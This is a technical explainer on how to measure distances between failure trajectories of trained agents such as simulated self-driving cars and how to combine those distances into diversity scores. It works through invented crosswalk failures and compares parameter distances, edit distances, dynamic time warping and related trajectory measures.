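# Measuring how different an agent's failures are: distances between failure trajectories and diversity scores for sets of them

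## What makes two agent failures different

Failure diversity is the degree to which the failures in a set differ from one another. People who test trained agents, such as driving programs, walking robots and game players, measure it to learn whether a search has found many weaknesses or the same one repeatedly. They first measure the difference between each pair of failures, then combine these values into one score for the set. Neither step has a standard method, and a bad choice in either can make repeats of one failure look like many different failures.

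### The terms, at a crosswalk

An agent, or policy, is a system that chooses an action at each step from what it observes. Engineers usually train agents by reinforcement learning, which gives them a numerical reward for good results and shifts their behaviour towards whatever earned it. Suppose an agent drives a simulated car towards a crosswalk. Several times a second, it receives its speed and sensor readings and sets the throttle and brake.

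The tester sets the scenario, which consists of starting conditions and disturbances given as parameters, and leaves the agent unchanged. For example, the car starts 40 metres from the crosswalk at 10 metres per second, and a pedestrian crosses from the left at 1 metre per second. The driving industry also has a stricter term, "concrete scenario". ASAM's *Terms and definitions*, a glossary from a standards body for vehicle simulation, defines it as a scenario with a fixed value for every parameter and variable at every point in time. One run of the agent in a scenario yields a trajectory, which is the sequence of states from start to end, along with the agent's actions if the simulator logs them. At the crosswalk, a state might hold the position and speed of the car and of the pedestrian.

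A failure is a run that breaks a stated requirement, which can be anything a tester can check. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) gives crashing, falling and missing the goal as examples of failures. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) uses "falsification" to mean the search for disturbances that make a system fail.

The fault is the weakness in the agent that causes failures, such as the car beginning to brake only once the pedestrian has entered its lane. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, which is a wrong state of the system that may lead to a failure. Someone has to judge what the fault is, because the log shows that a collision happened but not why.

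Surface variation changes how a failure looks, or how the simulator records it, without changing the underlying fault. The late-braking car will hit the pedestrian at dusk or at noon, whether the pedestrian comes from the left or the right. Logging the run at twenty frames a second instead of ten doubles the number of frames in the trajectory, but the car behaves the same. *Bug2Scenario* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) produces such variants deliberately by changing the weather or the position of other road users in a known crash while trying to keep its mechanism, so that engineers can check whether the fault remains after a software update.

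### Why a count of failures misleads

A search that has found one failure can often find another easily. If the car hits the pedestrian when it starts at 10.0 m/s, it will very likely do so at 10.1 m/s, and a search that makes small changes to failures it has already found soon fills its list with near-copies. Other kinds of search have this problem too. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019), one stress-testing run returned 25 failures of a single type.

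Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, ran six search methods for twelve hours each on the same driving agent in CARLA, a driving simulator. MDPFuzz found the most crashes, an average of 291 over five repetitions, compared with 157 for plain random testing. Kang and colleagues then clustered the crashes by trajectory. MDPFuzz's crashes fell into 2.0 clusters on average, and those from random testing into 6.2. (Two is probably the fewest clusters this method can produce, because the silhouette coefficient used to choose the number of clusters needs at least two. MDPFuzz's crashes may therefore be even more alike than a count of two implies.) All 291 had counted as "unique" because the paper treats two crashes as distinct if they differ in either the starting seed or the trajectory, and near-identical runs easily meet that criterion.

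Equal counts can also be misleading. In *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (2023), two methods each found 13 failures on average in one environment, but one method's failures were spread much more evenly over the clusters of agent behaviour, scoring 59% against 23% on an entropy measure. In *Dynasto*, Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026) started with roughly 200 unique failures for each of two driving controllers. They grouped these by their sequence of events, such as cut-ins and braking, and found about 12 patterns per controller.

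All of these results come from clustering, which depends on someone's choice of what to compare, so none of them is a count of faults. The best evidence for counting faults comes from ordinary software, where a fix can show whether two failures share a fault. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) took 57,142 inputs that crashed an old version of the program cxxfilt and ran them all on 812 later versions. It counted two crashes as the same bug if one minimal fix stopped both. All but about a hundred of the inputs traced back to nine bugs. A common automatic filter, which compares the paths that crashes take through the code, had classified 57,044 inputs as unique.

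The nine bugs were also very unevenly represented. One accounted for 31,103 inputs and another for two, so a tester who read a random hundred of the crashes would almost certainly miss the rarer one. Filters can also mistake separate bugs for one. *FirmReBugger* (2026) reports that the usual heuristics sometimes do this in firmware, where one bug can also crash along several execution paths.

The one-fix test does not apply cleanly to trained agents. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) points out that a neural network has no faulty line to patch and that engineers can address its faults only by retraining. It instead clusters the failing inputs and counts each cluster as one fault. Retraining also changes many things at once. Practice on late-braking crashes might also alter the gap that the car keeps to the traffic ahead, so two failures that vanish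 together need not have shared a fault. *CAFD* (2026) adopts the clustering estimate, and calls it "highly misleading" to compare methods for finding faults by their failure rates. The estimate is plausible, but any flaw in how the failures are compared also makes it less reliable.

When a driving system consists of separate modules, people can sometimes trace its failures to specific bugs. For *DriveFuzz* (2022), researchers replayed recorded drives and followed the data and control flow through each component, checking, for instance, whether the sensors had read the surroundings correctly. They traced the misbehaviour to 34 bugs in two driving systems and the simulator, and listed every kind of misbehaviour each bug had caused across scenarios. This takes a lot of work per crash, and a single network that turns sensor readings directly into braking has far fewer places to look for the cause.

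### Conditions, course and outcome

Without a post-mortem of that kind, a tester can compare two failures at three levels: the conditions that set them up (the scenario), the course of the run (the trajectory), and the outcome (what the car hit, and how hard). The tester wants to compare faults, but has to infer them from these three levels.

Papers on agent testing commonly distinguish only between input diversity and output diversity. *The Pursuit of Diversity* and Kang and colleagues both cluster environment settings to measure input diversity and trajectories to measure output diversity. The outcome is then represented only by the last few states of a long sequence, and in one experiment those states led to a different conclusion than the rest of the run.

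The experiment used Lunar Lander, a benchmark in which the agent has to set a spacecraft down on a pad. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, recorded where and how fast the craft first touched the ground, and separately the state in which the run ended. Searches built to seek variety found failures with many different first touchdowns, yet the final states of those failures lay closer together than the ones random testing produced. Their interpretation is that the craft came down in various places and then struck the same edge of the landscape on its way to the pad. Whether one fault or several lay behind those crashes, neither measurement can decide. (Mazouni and colleagues use the word "fault" for every input that makes the agent fail, so their fault counts are failure counts in the terms used here.)

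Comparing failures by outcome takes the least work, but it is also the easiest comparison to read too much into. Cao and colleagues build on a testing tool that sorts failures into collisions, red-light violations, lane invasions and immobility, and they point out that two collisions can arise from quite different interactions. Even failures with the same outcome and nearly the same conditions can have different causes. In an example from Kang and colleagues, a car hits the same obstacle from two slightly different starting positions, once because it misjudged the situation and once because it responded slowly.

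### Six invented failures

The table lists six invented failures of the crosswalk car, which later calculations also use. Every run starts 40 metres from the crosswalk. Because the failures are invented, the values in the last column are certain, which they never are for a real agent.

| Failure | Car's start speed | Pedestrian | Course of the run | Outcome | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 10 m/s | from the left, 1.0 m/s | brakes 3 m before the crosswalk | hits the pedestrian at 8 m/s | late braking |
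| L2 | 10 m/s | from the right, 1.0 m/s | brakes 3 m before the crosswalk | hits the pedestrian at 8 m/s | late braking |
| L3 | 12 m/s | from the left, 1.4 m/s | brakes 5 m before the crosswalk | hits the pedestrian at 9.2 m/s | late braking |
| L4 | 14 m/s | from the left, 1.8 m/s | brakes 8 m before the crosswalk | hits the pedestrian at 10 m/s | late braking |
| R | 12 m/s | from the left, 1.4 m/s | follows 4 m behind another car, which stops for the pedestrian | hits the car ahead at a closing speed of 3 m/s | following too closely |
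| S | 10 m/s | from the left, 1.0 m/s | a false sensor reading shows a clear road, and the car accelerates | hits the pedestrian at 12 m/s | trust in a single false reading |

The car always brakes at 6 m/s², so in L1 it is still moving at √(10² − 2 × 6 × 3) = 8 m/s when it reaches the pedestrian. The simulator adds random sensor noise in every run, so S can differ from L1 even though all their listed conditions are the same.

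The six failures come from three faults. L1 and L2 are mirror images, the simplest kind of surface variation. L1 and L4 differ in every number at every level but come from the same fault. L1 and S start from the same conditions and both end with the car hitting the pedestrian; only the course of the run shows that the car braked in one and sped up in the other. L3 and R have the same listed speeds, though R has another car on the road, and they differ in both course and outcome. A tester who compared only start speeds would put L1 right beside S and far from L4, even though L1 shares its fault with L4 and not with S.

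### From a distance to a score

A distance measures how different two failures are, and a diversity score measures how varied a whole set of failures is. Six failures form 15 pairs, so the score has to condense 15 distances into one number. Distinguishing the two helps because a score can summarize sensible distances badly, and no summary can correct for a distance that compares the wrong things.

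The distance d(x, y) between failures x and y should be zero when x and y are identical, and it should be symmetric, so that d(x, y) = d(y, x). Zero can also be the right distance between runs that are not identical. For example, a distance that ignored left and right would be zero between L1 and L2, which is better for counting faults.

Many distances, though not all useful ones, also obey the triangle inequality, d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z), which means that a detour through y is never shorter than going directly from x to z. The plain difference in start speed obeys it, because L1 to L3 is 2 m/s, L3 to L4 is 2 m/s, and L1 to L4 is 4 m/s. The squared difference does not, because 4 + 4 is less than 16. A measure that violates the inequality can still rank pairs sensibly, and the squared difference ranks them in the same order as the plain one. But d(x, y) + d(y, z) is then no longer a reliable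 upper bound on d(x, z), and search methods that use that bound to save time can return the wrong neighbours.

Some diversity scores, the Vendi score among them, work from similarities instead. A kernel, or similarity function, gives 1 for identical failures and a value near 0 for unrelated ones. A common way to get one from a distance is

k(x, y) = exp(−d(x, y)² / 2σ²)

where σ, the bandwidth, fixes how far apart two failures must be to count as different, in the same units as d. Take start speed as the distance again and set σ to 2 m/s. L1 and L3 are 2 m/s apart and get a similarity of exp(−0.5) = 0.61; L1 and L4 are 4 m/s apart and get exp(−2) = 0.14. With σ at 10 m/s the same two pairs come out at 0.98 and 0.92, and all six failures look like near-copies of one another. With σ at 0.5 m/s both pairs come out below 0.001, as if they had nothing in common.

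So the tester can get almost any similarity between L1 and L4 by changing σ. But L1 and S have equal start speeds, so d is 0 and their similarity is 1 for every σ, even though one car was braking and the other was accelerating.

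## Distance between scenario parameters

The tester sets other scenario parameters besides start speed. Comparing every parameter gives the easiest distance to compute between two failures, because the tester already has the values and needs no recording of the run. The tester can even compare a new scenario with earlier failures before running it. AutoFuzz, the tool in *Neural Network Guided Evolutionary Fuzzing for Finding Traffic Violations of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), drops candidate scenarios that closely resemble violations it has already found, which saves about 40 seconds of simulation for each one.

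### From a list of parameters to one number

Three more invented failures of the crosswalk car each have three parameters: the car's start speed in metres per second, the delay in seconds before the pedestrian steps out, and the height of the sun in degrees.

| Failure | Speed, delay, sun | Raw distance from base | Scaled distance from base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | (11.1, 1.0, 10) | 0 | 0 |
| High sun | (11.1, 1.0, 80) | 70 | 0.78 |
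| Late pedestrian | (11.1, 1.6, 10) | 0.6 | 0.20 |

The raw distances mix degrees with seconds, so their sizes mean little. If the tester recorded the delay in milliseconds, the 0.6 would become 600 and the late pedestrian would be the more unusual failure.

Scaling removes the units by dividing each difference by the range of its parameter. With a range of 90° for the sun and 3 s for the delay, the distances become 70/90 = 0.78 and 0.6/3 = 0.20, so the sun still dominates. But a car that detects pedestrians by radar would not react to the sun, while in 0.6 s it travels 6.7 metres, which could decide whether it stops in time.

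The distances also depend on the range the tester chooses. If the tester allowed delays of up to 10 s, the late pedestrian would be only 0.06 from the base. Some testers use the smallest and largest values in the data as the range. In this set of three, that would put both failures at a distance of exactly 1 from the base, and adding one failure with an extreme delay would shrink every other difference in delay. Fixing the ranges before the search avoids this problem and keeps distances comparable between searches.

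Categorical parameters, such as the type of vehicle ahead, have no range, so the usual rule is a distance of 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. A different vehicle type then counts as much as moving the sun from the horizon to directly overhead. Another rule is needed when a parameter exists in only one of the two scenarios, as with the gap to the car ahead in failure R, since L3 has no car ahead. One option is to treat the car's presence as a category and compare gaps only when both scenarios have a car ahead.

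The last step combines the scaled differences δ₁, …, δₙ, each with a weight w that is 1 unless the tester has a reason to change it:

Euclidean: d = √(w₁δ₁² + … + wₙδₙ²)

Manhattan: d = w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ

The two agree when only one parameter differs. Between the high-sun and late-pedestrian failures two parameters differ, and the Euclidean distance is √(0.78² + 0.20²) = 0.80 while the Manhattan distance is 0.98. The gap widens when there are many small differences. Ten parameters that each differ by 0.1 add up to a Manhattan distance of 1.0 but a Euclidean distance of only 0.32. Names are not a reliable guide to which one a paper used. The "Euclidean diversity" of Neelofar and Aleti (2024), in *Towards Reliable AI*, averages the scaled absolute differences, which makes it a Manhattan distance divided by the number of parameters. (Statisticians know this averaged form, with matches and mismatches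 for categories, as Gower's distance.)

AutoFuzz counts the parameters that differ instead of adding up the differences. By default, a numerical parameter differs if its two values are at least 50% of its range apart, and two violations are unique if at least 10% of the parameters differ. Under those defaults, the high-sun failure is unique compared with the base, and the late-pedestrian failure is a duplicate. In one kind of scenario, AutoFuzz found 575 "unique" violations by a single learned controller in 700 simulations, but the controller probably had far fewer faults than that.

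### Roads and other structured inputs

Some inputs don't fit into a fixed list of parameters. To test whether a car can keep its lane, a tester mostly varies the shape of the road, which is a curve of any length. Blattner, Birchler and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity-guided Search Exploration for Self-driving Cars Test Generation through Frenet Space Encoding*, represent each road as 50 curvature values and treat two roads as duplicates if their Euclidean distance is below 0.2. By that limit, all but about 300 of the 1,174 roads they generated duplicated a road in their generator's training data.

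The weakness of comparing two roads point by point is that starting a bend one step later can change every value along it. Suppose one road turns by 10, 20, 30, 20, 10 and 0 degrees at successive points, and another by 0, 10, 20, 30, 20 and 10. The second road has the same bend one step later, but the two roads differ at all six points.

An edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, handles this better. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one list into the other. Here two edits are enough, inserting a 0 at the start and deleting the 0 at the end. Measured angles rarely match exactly, so practical versions usually give a substitution less weight when the two angles are similar. *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (2020) uses a weighted edit distance over angles and road points in its testing tool,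 DeepJanus.

Jaccard distance ignores order. The tester cuts each road into standard segments, divides the number of segments the two roads share by the number that appear in either, and subtracts the result from 1. If one road consists of a straight, a 30° left and a 60° right, and the other of a straight, a 30° left and a 90° left, they share two of four segments, so their distance is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. A road that bends left and then right is at distance zero from one with the same bends in reverse order, which is a poor result if the car fails because it enters the second bend too fast.

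Any distance that uses map coordinates can treat two roads as different when one is just a rotated copy of the other. A straight 100-metre road heading north and another heading east from the same point end 141 metres apart, though the driving task is the same. Turning angles avoid this problem because they describe each segment relative to the one before. Another solution is to move both roads to a common starting point and rotate one until it fits the other as closely as possible. Klikovits, Riccio and colleagues planned to do this in *Does Road Diversity Really Matter in Testing Automated Driving Systems?* (2022). For Dave2, a neural network that steers from camera images, they planned to analyse runs both with and without rotation, because Dave2 reacts to the position of the sun and to the car's own shadow, so a rotated road may be a different test.

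### Large distances without a new fault

Irrelevant parameters distort the distance most, because a search can keep changing them without changing the failure. The AutoFuzz paper gives the example of a car that hits a stationary pedestrian. A search can produce an unlimited number of "different" violations by moving a second pedestrian who is far from the crash, or a vehicle in another lane. The paper's threshold rule makes this harder but doesn't prevent it. With 26 parameters, a typical number in the paper's experiments, a violation needs to differ in only three to count as different, and all three can be irrelevant.

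Irrelevant parameters also obscure differences in the relevant ones. The squared difference between two uniform random values in [0, 1] averages 1/6, so 20 irrelevant parameters that vary randomly over that range produce a typical Euclidean distance of √(20/6) = 1.83 on their own. If the one relevant parameter also differs by its full range, the distance rises only to 2.08, a 14% increase.

Mirror images are another source of false variety. Take the six crosswalk failures from the earlier table and let the start speed range over 20 m/s and the pedestrian's speed over 2 m/s. The side the pedestrian comes from is a category. The Manhattan distances from L1 are then:

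| Compared with L1 | Distance | Same fault as L1? |
|---|---|---|
| L2 (pedestrian from the other side) | 1.0 | yes |
| L4 (faster car, faster pedestrian) | 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 | yes |
| S (false sensor reading) | 0 | no |

That order is the reverse of what the tester needs. To fix the mirror problem, the tester can reflect one scenario, measure again and keep the smaller distance, which puts L1 and L2 at zero. This is safe only if the agent treats both sides alike. On a real two-lane road, a pedestrian crossing from one side reaches the car's lane sooner than one crossing from the other, and a car might fail only on left-hand bends.

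One scenario can also have several encodings. Suppose vehicle 1 is parked 20 metres ahead and vehicle 2, an identical model, is parked 50 metres ahead. Swapping the two changes nothing on the road, but when positions are scaled by a range of 100 metres, the distance between the two encodings is √(0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.42. Sorting the vehicles by distance before comparing scenarios solves this. DeepJanus has the same problem because it compares pairs of roads, and the order within a pair doesn't matter. It tries both ways of matching the roads and keeps the smaller average distance.

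### Small distances that hide a real difference

An agent can respond very differently to nearly the same input. In an example from the AutoFuzz paper, the agent follows a car that blocks its view of a pedestrian. When the leading car drives at 3 m/s, the agent sees the pedestrian late and hits them. At 4 m/s, it sees the pedestrian earlier and brakes in time. At 2 m/s, it sees the pedestrian late but is moving slowly enough to stop. Each 1 m/s change is a normalized distance of only 0.1 on the 0–10 m/s range that the paper uses to illustrate its thresholds.

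DeepJanus deliberately searches for such flips, in the form of pairs of similar roads where the car keeps its lane on one and leaves it on the other. For the better-trained of two driving networks, the roads where the car kept its lane had an average edit distance of 56.0 from a straight road, and the paired roads where it left its lane had an average of 57.2.

Both examples are flips between a pass and a failure. A flip from one fault to another is harder to document, since someone has to diagnose both failures, but there is no reason to expect the agent's behavior to change more smoothly in that case. Lowering the duplicate threshold is a poor solution because it keeps the near-copies that the threshold was meant to remove, along with more of the close pairs that differ in fault.

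### Whether diverse inputs produce diverse runs

Klikovits and colleagues designed a study to test whether these weaknesses are common enough to matter in practice when comparing roads. It was a registered report, meaning they published the plan before carrying out the analysis. They combined nine distances between roads, including edit distance, Jaccard distance and two curve-matching methods (discrete Fréchet distance and dynamic time warping), with five ways of turning pairwise distances into a score. They also included two scores that needed no pairwise distances, which brought the total to 47 measures.

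The data were more than 97,000 roads with simulated drives by two agents, Dave2 and BeamNG.AI. BeamNG.AI plans its path by rule from perfect knowledge of the road. The plan was to draw random sets of 10, 20, 50 and 100 roads, 100 sets of each size, and to check whether sets with more varied roads also had more varied driving. Twenty values would describe each drive: the mean, minimum, maximum and standard deviation of speed, acceleration, braking, steering and position in the lane. The distance between two drives would be the Euclidean distance between their scaled values, and an entropy measure would turn those distances into a score for the set.

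The results came out in June 2026 under the same title. Klikovits, Riccio and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to 53 measures and found that road diversity correlated strongly with behavioural diversity. The best measure, Feature Map, reached a correlation of 0.95 and took very little time to compute.

This is good evidence that input distance works for choosing a varied set of roads to test on, but weaker evidence that it works for counting faults. The correlation is between whole sets, so it can be high even if the distance is misleading for many individual pairs. The study also covers driving in general, and a hundred failures from one search will resemble one another far more than a hundred roads out of 97,000. In lane keeping, the road is nearly the whole scenario, so few irrelevant parameters can inflate the distance. Even so, roads of different shapes can be redundant, and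 *Coverage-Guided Road Selection and Prioritization for Efficient Testing in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) proposes a filter that removes roads on which the car behaves equivalently.

Neelofar and Aleti compared input diversity with the number of failing scenarios. They used two existing suites of driving tests, with 28,964 and 5,639 scenarios, and drew 30 samples of 2,500 scenarios with failure rates from 5% to 75%. Their averaged parameter distance had a moderate to high positive correlation with the number of failures, but it wasn't statistically significant in both suites. Shannon's index, which measures how evenly a parameter's values are spread, had a strong positive correlation in one suite and a negative one in the other.

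Because Neelofar and Aleti set the share of failures themselves, these correlations mostly reflect whether failing scenarios were more spread out than safe ones in each suite. That depends on the agent and on how the suite was built, so it is unsurprising that the result differed between the suites. Neither suite came with a count of faults.

### Weighting parameters by their effect

A tester can give irrelevant parameters less weight by measuring the effect of each one, rerunning a scenario with only that parameter changed. Suppose that varying the sun's position across its whole range shifts the point where the car starts braking by 0.1 metres, while varying the pedestrian's delay across its range shifts it by 4 metres. Dividing each effect by the larger one gives weights of 0.025 for the sun and 1 for the delay. The weighted Manhattan distance from the base failure is then 0.78 × 0.025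 = 0.02 for the high sun and 0.20 for the late pedestrian. This places the late pedestrian farther from the base failure than the high sun, which is much more sensible given their effects on braking.

However, computing the distance now requires simulation runs. AutoFuzz's largest scenario has 47 parameters, and testing five values of each, with three runs per value to average out noise, would take nearly eight hours at 40 seconds a run. Changing one parameter at a time can also miss effects that depend on a combination of parameters. For example, a low sun might matter only when the pedestrian is standing in front of it. The weights apply only to the version of the agent they were measured on, so the tester has to measure them again after retraining.

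Neelofar and Aleti select parameters by their effect on the outcome. They group similar parameters, take one from each group so that near-duplicates don't count twice, and keep the combination that best predicts whether a run fails. They then place every scenario on a two-dimensional map. The area covered by the whole suite had a very low correlation with the number of failures. The correlation was very high for the area where failures outnumber safe runs, but this is partly due to the sampling, since a sample with more failures will tend to have a larger failing region.

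Selecting parameters this way can also miss the ones that separate the agent's faults, because those may not be the ones that best predict whether it fails. For example, high speed could make both late braking and close following more likely to end in a crash. The presence of a car ahead distinguishes those two faults but might hardly change the failure rate. Weights based on how the run changes are less prone to this problem, because a following car and a braking car behave differently even when both crash. But weights can only scale differences that exist in the parameters, so they cannot separate L1 and S, whose parameters are identical.

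## Distance between state trajectories

A distance between trajectories can separate L1 and S because it compares the recorded states. Before choosing a formula, the tester has to decide which variables to compare, which part of the run to use, and how to match steps between runs of different lengths, and these decisions can matter more than the formula.

### Variables and window

*Assessing the Quality of Concrete Scenarios Generated from Scenario Classes* (Putze, de Graaff and colleagues, 2026) records every road user's position, velocity and acceleration along two axes at each step. Its distances compare all road users at once, so both runs have to contain the same ones. This rules out comparing L3, which has no car ahead, with the close-following failure, which has one. A tester can get around this by recording only the agent's own car, or its gap to whatever it hit.

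Putze and colleagues also drop the units and weight all variables equally, saying they see no obvious argument for equal or unequal weights. Position then tends to dominate the distance. Suppose that at one step two cars are 20 m apart and differ by 2 m/s in speed, and one brakes at 6 m/s² while the other accelerates at 4 m/s². The Euclidean distance is √(20² + 2² + 10²) = 22.4. If both cars were braking equally hard, it would be 20.1, so the difference between braking and accelerating adds only 12%. Dividing each variable by a range fixed in advance, as with scenario parameters, reduces this problem.

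Three of the crosswalk failures show how much the distance depends on the variable and the time window. Suppose the simulator logs each run ten times a second, and the car in S accelerates at 4 m/s² over the last 5.5 metres, reaching the listed 12 m/s. The table gives the average difference per step. The whole-run comparison goes from the start until the shorter run ends, and the last-half-second comparison covers the five samples up to the impact.

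| What the tester compares | L1 and S (different faults) | L1 and L4 (same fault) |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, whole run | 0.17 m/s | 3.6 m/s |
| Acceleration, whole run | 0.95 m/s² | 1.4 m/s² |
| Speed, last half-second | 2.1 m/s | 2.1 m/s |
| Acceleration, last half-second | 8.8 m/s² | 1.2 m/s² |

L1 is closer to L4 than to S only in the last row. Over the whole run, L1 and S look alike because both cars spend about three and a half seconds driving at a steady 10 m/s. Long uneventful lead-ins like this one dilute the difference between the failures. They can also make similar failures look different, because two cars that took different routes to the same crosswalk will be far apart for most of the run even if they fail there in the same way.

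Cropping to the moments before the failure deals with both problems. To remove duplicates, Humeniuk and colleagues keep only the last eight steps before a collision and describe them with 24 numbers in total, which are normalised relative positions and speeds. Two failures count as duplicates when the Euclidean distance between their lists of numbers is below a threshold. They calibrated this threshold on about 100 scenarios they had selected by hand as similar or distinct, so it has at least some basis in human judgement.

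*SBFT Tool Competition 2023* (Biagiola, Peltomäki and colleagues, 2023) also cropped to the failure, but did not use a trajectory distance. Six tools generated driving tests to make a simulated car leave its lane, and the organisers placed each failure on a map with four features, two describing the road and two the driving. They computed the features only from the road within 30 metres of the failure, because only a short part of a long road determines whether the car leaves its lane. The duration of a window measured in metres depends on the car's speed. At the competition's speed limits, 30 metres took one agent 1.5 seconds and the other 4.3 seconds.

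A short window can also cut out the mistake. In L4 the car starts braking 0.67 seconds before impact, but its error was doing nothing in the seconds before that. Other mistakes, such as following too closely, can last for the whole run. If the failure is that the car never moves, there is no crash to mark where the window should end. The shortest possible window keeps only the final state, which makes L1 and L2 identical but discards the course of the run, as it did with the Lunar Lander crashes.

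### Runs of unequal length

L1 lasts 4.0 seconds and L4 lasts 2.95, so their steps can't all be paired. The simplest fix is to drop the extra steps at the end of the longer run. *Behaviorally Diverse Traffic Simulation via Reinforcement Learning* (Shiroshita, Maruyama et al., 2020) does this to compare driving policies, and it does little harm there because the paper uses only runs that reached the goal. When the runs are failures, it removes the longer run's crash. L1 begins to brake after 3.7 seconds, so the whole-run comparison with L4 in the table above includes none of its braking. Counting steps backwards from the failure avoids this.

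Another remedy is to pad the end of the shorter run with zeros. *The Pursuit of Diversity* pads trajectories this way before clustering them to count "unique failures". Suppose one log gives a car's position in metres at six successive steps as 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, and a second log of the same run continues for two more steps with the car standing at 4. Padding turns the first log into 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 0, 0, as if the car had jumped back to its starting point, and the two logs differ by an average of 1 metre per step. If the map's origin were 100 metres further back, the average difference would be 26 metres. Repeating the last state instead gives a difference of 0 in both cases.

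Putze and colleagues resample both runs to the same number of steps, so that step 250 of 500 is the halfway point of each. This keeps the ending but stretches the short run. Braking takes up the last 8% of L1 and the last 23% of L4, so the method compares some of L4's braking with L1's steady driving.

Corso and colleagues cut each run into n segments and replace each segment by its average position. With c₁ⁱ and c₂ⁱ as the average positions in segment i of the two runs, their distance is

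D(τ₁, τ₂) = (1/n) · (‖c₁¹ − c₂¹‖ + … + ‖c₁ⁿ − c₂ⁿ‖)

Averaging cancels small errors that point in opposite directions. It also hides brief events. A 2-metre swerve lasting one step in a ten-step segment moves the segment's average by only 0.2 metres.

### The same stop, one step later

Even runs of equal length can be out of step. Consider the positions of a car in three short runs (this R is unrelated to the crosswalk failure of that name):

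P = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 4

Q = 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4

R = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5

In P the car drives to 4 and stops. In Q it does the same one step later. In R it never stops.

The simplest comparison pairs each step of one trajectory with the same-numbered step of the other and averages the differences. *Iterative Batch Reinforcement Learning via Safe Diversified Model-based Policy Search* (Najib, Depeweg and Swazinna, 2024) calls this the lock-step Euclidean distance. P and Q differ by 1 at four of the six steps, so their distance is 4/6 ≈ 0.67. P and R differ by 1 only at the last step, so their distance is 1/6 ≈ 0.17. By this measure, Q, the delayed copy of P, is four times as far from P as R, the run in which the car fails to stop.

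Segment averages do not help here. With three segments of two steps each, P becomes 0.5, 2.5, 4; Q becomes 0, 1.5, 3.5; and R becomes 0.5, 2.5, 4.5. The distance from P is still 0.67 to Q and 0.17 to R. Q is never ahead of P, so averaging does not cancel any of the differences between them.

Dynamic time warping lets one step in a run match several in the other, as long as the matches never go backwards. It always matches the first steps with each other and the last steps with each other, and among all permitted matchings it takes the one with the smallest total difference. To find it, a program fills in a table in which D(i, j) is the lowest cost of matching the first i steps of one run with the first j steps of the other:

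D(i, j) = |pᵢ − qⱼ| + min{D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1), D(i−1, j−1)}

The table starts with D(1, 1) = |p₁ − q₁|, and entries outside it count as infinite. For P and Q, the first step of P matches both zeros in Q, so D(1, 1) and D(1, 2) are 0. The values 1, 2, 3 and 4 then match, which keeps D(2, 3), D(3, 4), D(4, 5) and D(5, 6) at 0. The second 4 in P also matches the last step of Q, so D(6, 6) is 0. For P and R, every step matches until the last, where the difference between 4 and 5 adds 1. The distance is therefore 0 for P and Q and 1 for P and R, so Q is closer to P than R is, the reverse of the lock-step order.

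The discrete Fréchet distance uses the same kind of matching but keeps the largest difference instead of the sum:

F(i, j) = max{|pᵢ − qⱼ|, min{F(i−1, j), F(i, j−1), F(i−1, j−1)}}

It also gives 0 for P and Q and 1 for P and R.

The Hausdorff distance compares two runs without the matching. It is the largest distance from any point in either run to the nearest point in the other. *A Survey on Trajectory Data Management, Analytics, and Learning* (2020) notes that it ignores the order of the points. A car that drives from 0 to 4 and one that reverses from 4 to 0 are therefore at distance zero.

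*REACT* (Altmann, Davignon and colleagues, 2024) averages the nearest-point gaps instead of taking the largest, and uses the result to choose varied demonstrations of an agent's behaviour. Before comparing runs, it deletes consecutive repeats of a state, which removes the stop from P. If an agent fails by freezing in front of an obstacle, this step removes most of the evidence of the failure.

EDR is a version of the edit distance used for roads that works on measured positions, treating two positions as equal if they lie within a chosen tolerance of each other. With a tolerance of 0.5 metres, turning P into the delayed copy Q takes two edits (insert a 0, delete a 4) and turning P into R takes one, so Q is again farther from P than R is.

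The longest common subsequence (LCSS) is the longest series of matching positions that occurs in the same order in both runs, with gaps allowed. *Simple Distances for Trajectories via Landmarks* (2018) turns it into a distance by dividing the length of the LCSS by the length of the longer run and subtracting the result from 1. P shares five of six positions with each of Q and R, so both distances are 0.17.

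| Distance | P and Q | P and R | Work per pair | Respects order | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock-step mean | 0.67 | 0.17 | n | yes | yes, for runs of equal length |
| Segment-averaged, 3 segments | 0.67 | 0.17 | m + n | between segments only | yes, for a fixed number of segments |
| Dynamic time warping | 0 | 1 | mn | yes | no |
| Discrete Fréchet | 0 | 1 | mn | yes | yes |
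| Hausdorff | 0 | 1 | mn | no | yes |
| Average nearest point | 0 | 0.08 | mn | no | no |
| Edit distance, tolerance 0.5 m | 2 | 1 | mn | yes | no |
| LCSS distance, tolerance 0.5 m | 0.17 | 0.17 | mn | yes | no |

Here m and n are the numbers of steps in the two runs. MDPFuzz found an average of 291 crashes in the CARLA experiment, which form 42,195 pairs. If each run had 400 steps, comparing all the pairs would need about 17 million differences in lock-step or about 6.8 billion table entries with time warping. Cropping each run to 40 steps would cut the table entries to about 68 million.

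*Spatio-Temporal Trajectory Similarity Measures* (2023), a survey, lists time warping and LCSS as non-metric. For example, time warping breaks the triangle inequality for the sequences x = 0, 1, 1, 2, y = 0, 1, 2, 2 and z = 0, 2, 2, 2. The distance is 0 from x to y and 1 from y to z, but 2 from x to z, because each 1 in x has to match a 0 or a 2 in z, which adds 1 to the distance. Kernels built from time warping can also break a condition that the Vendi score relies on.

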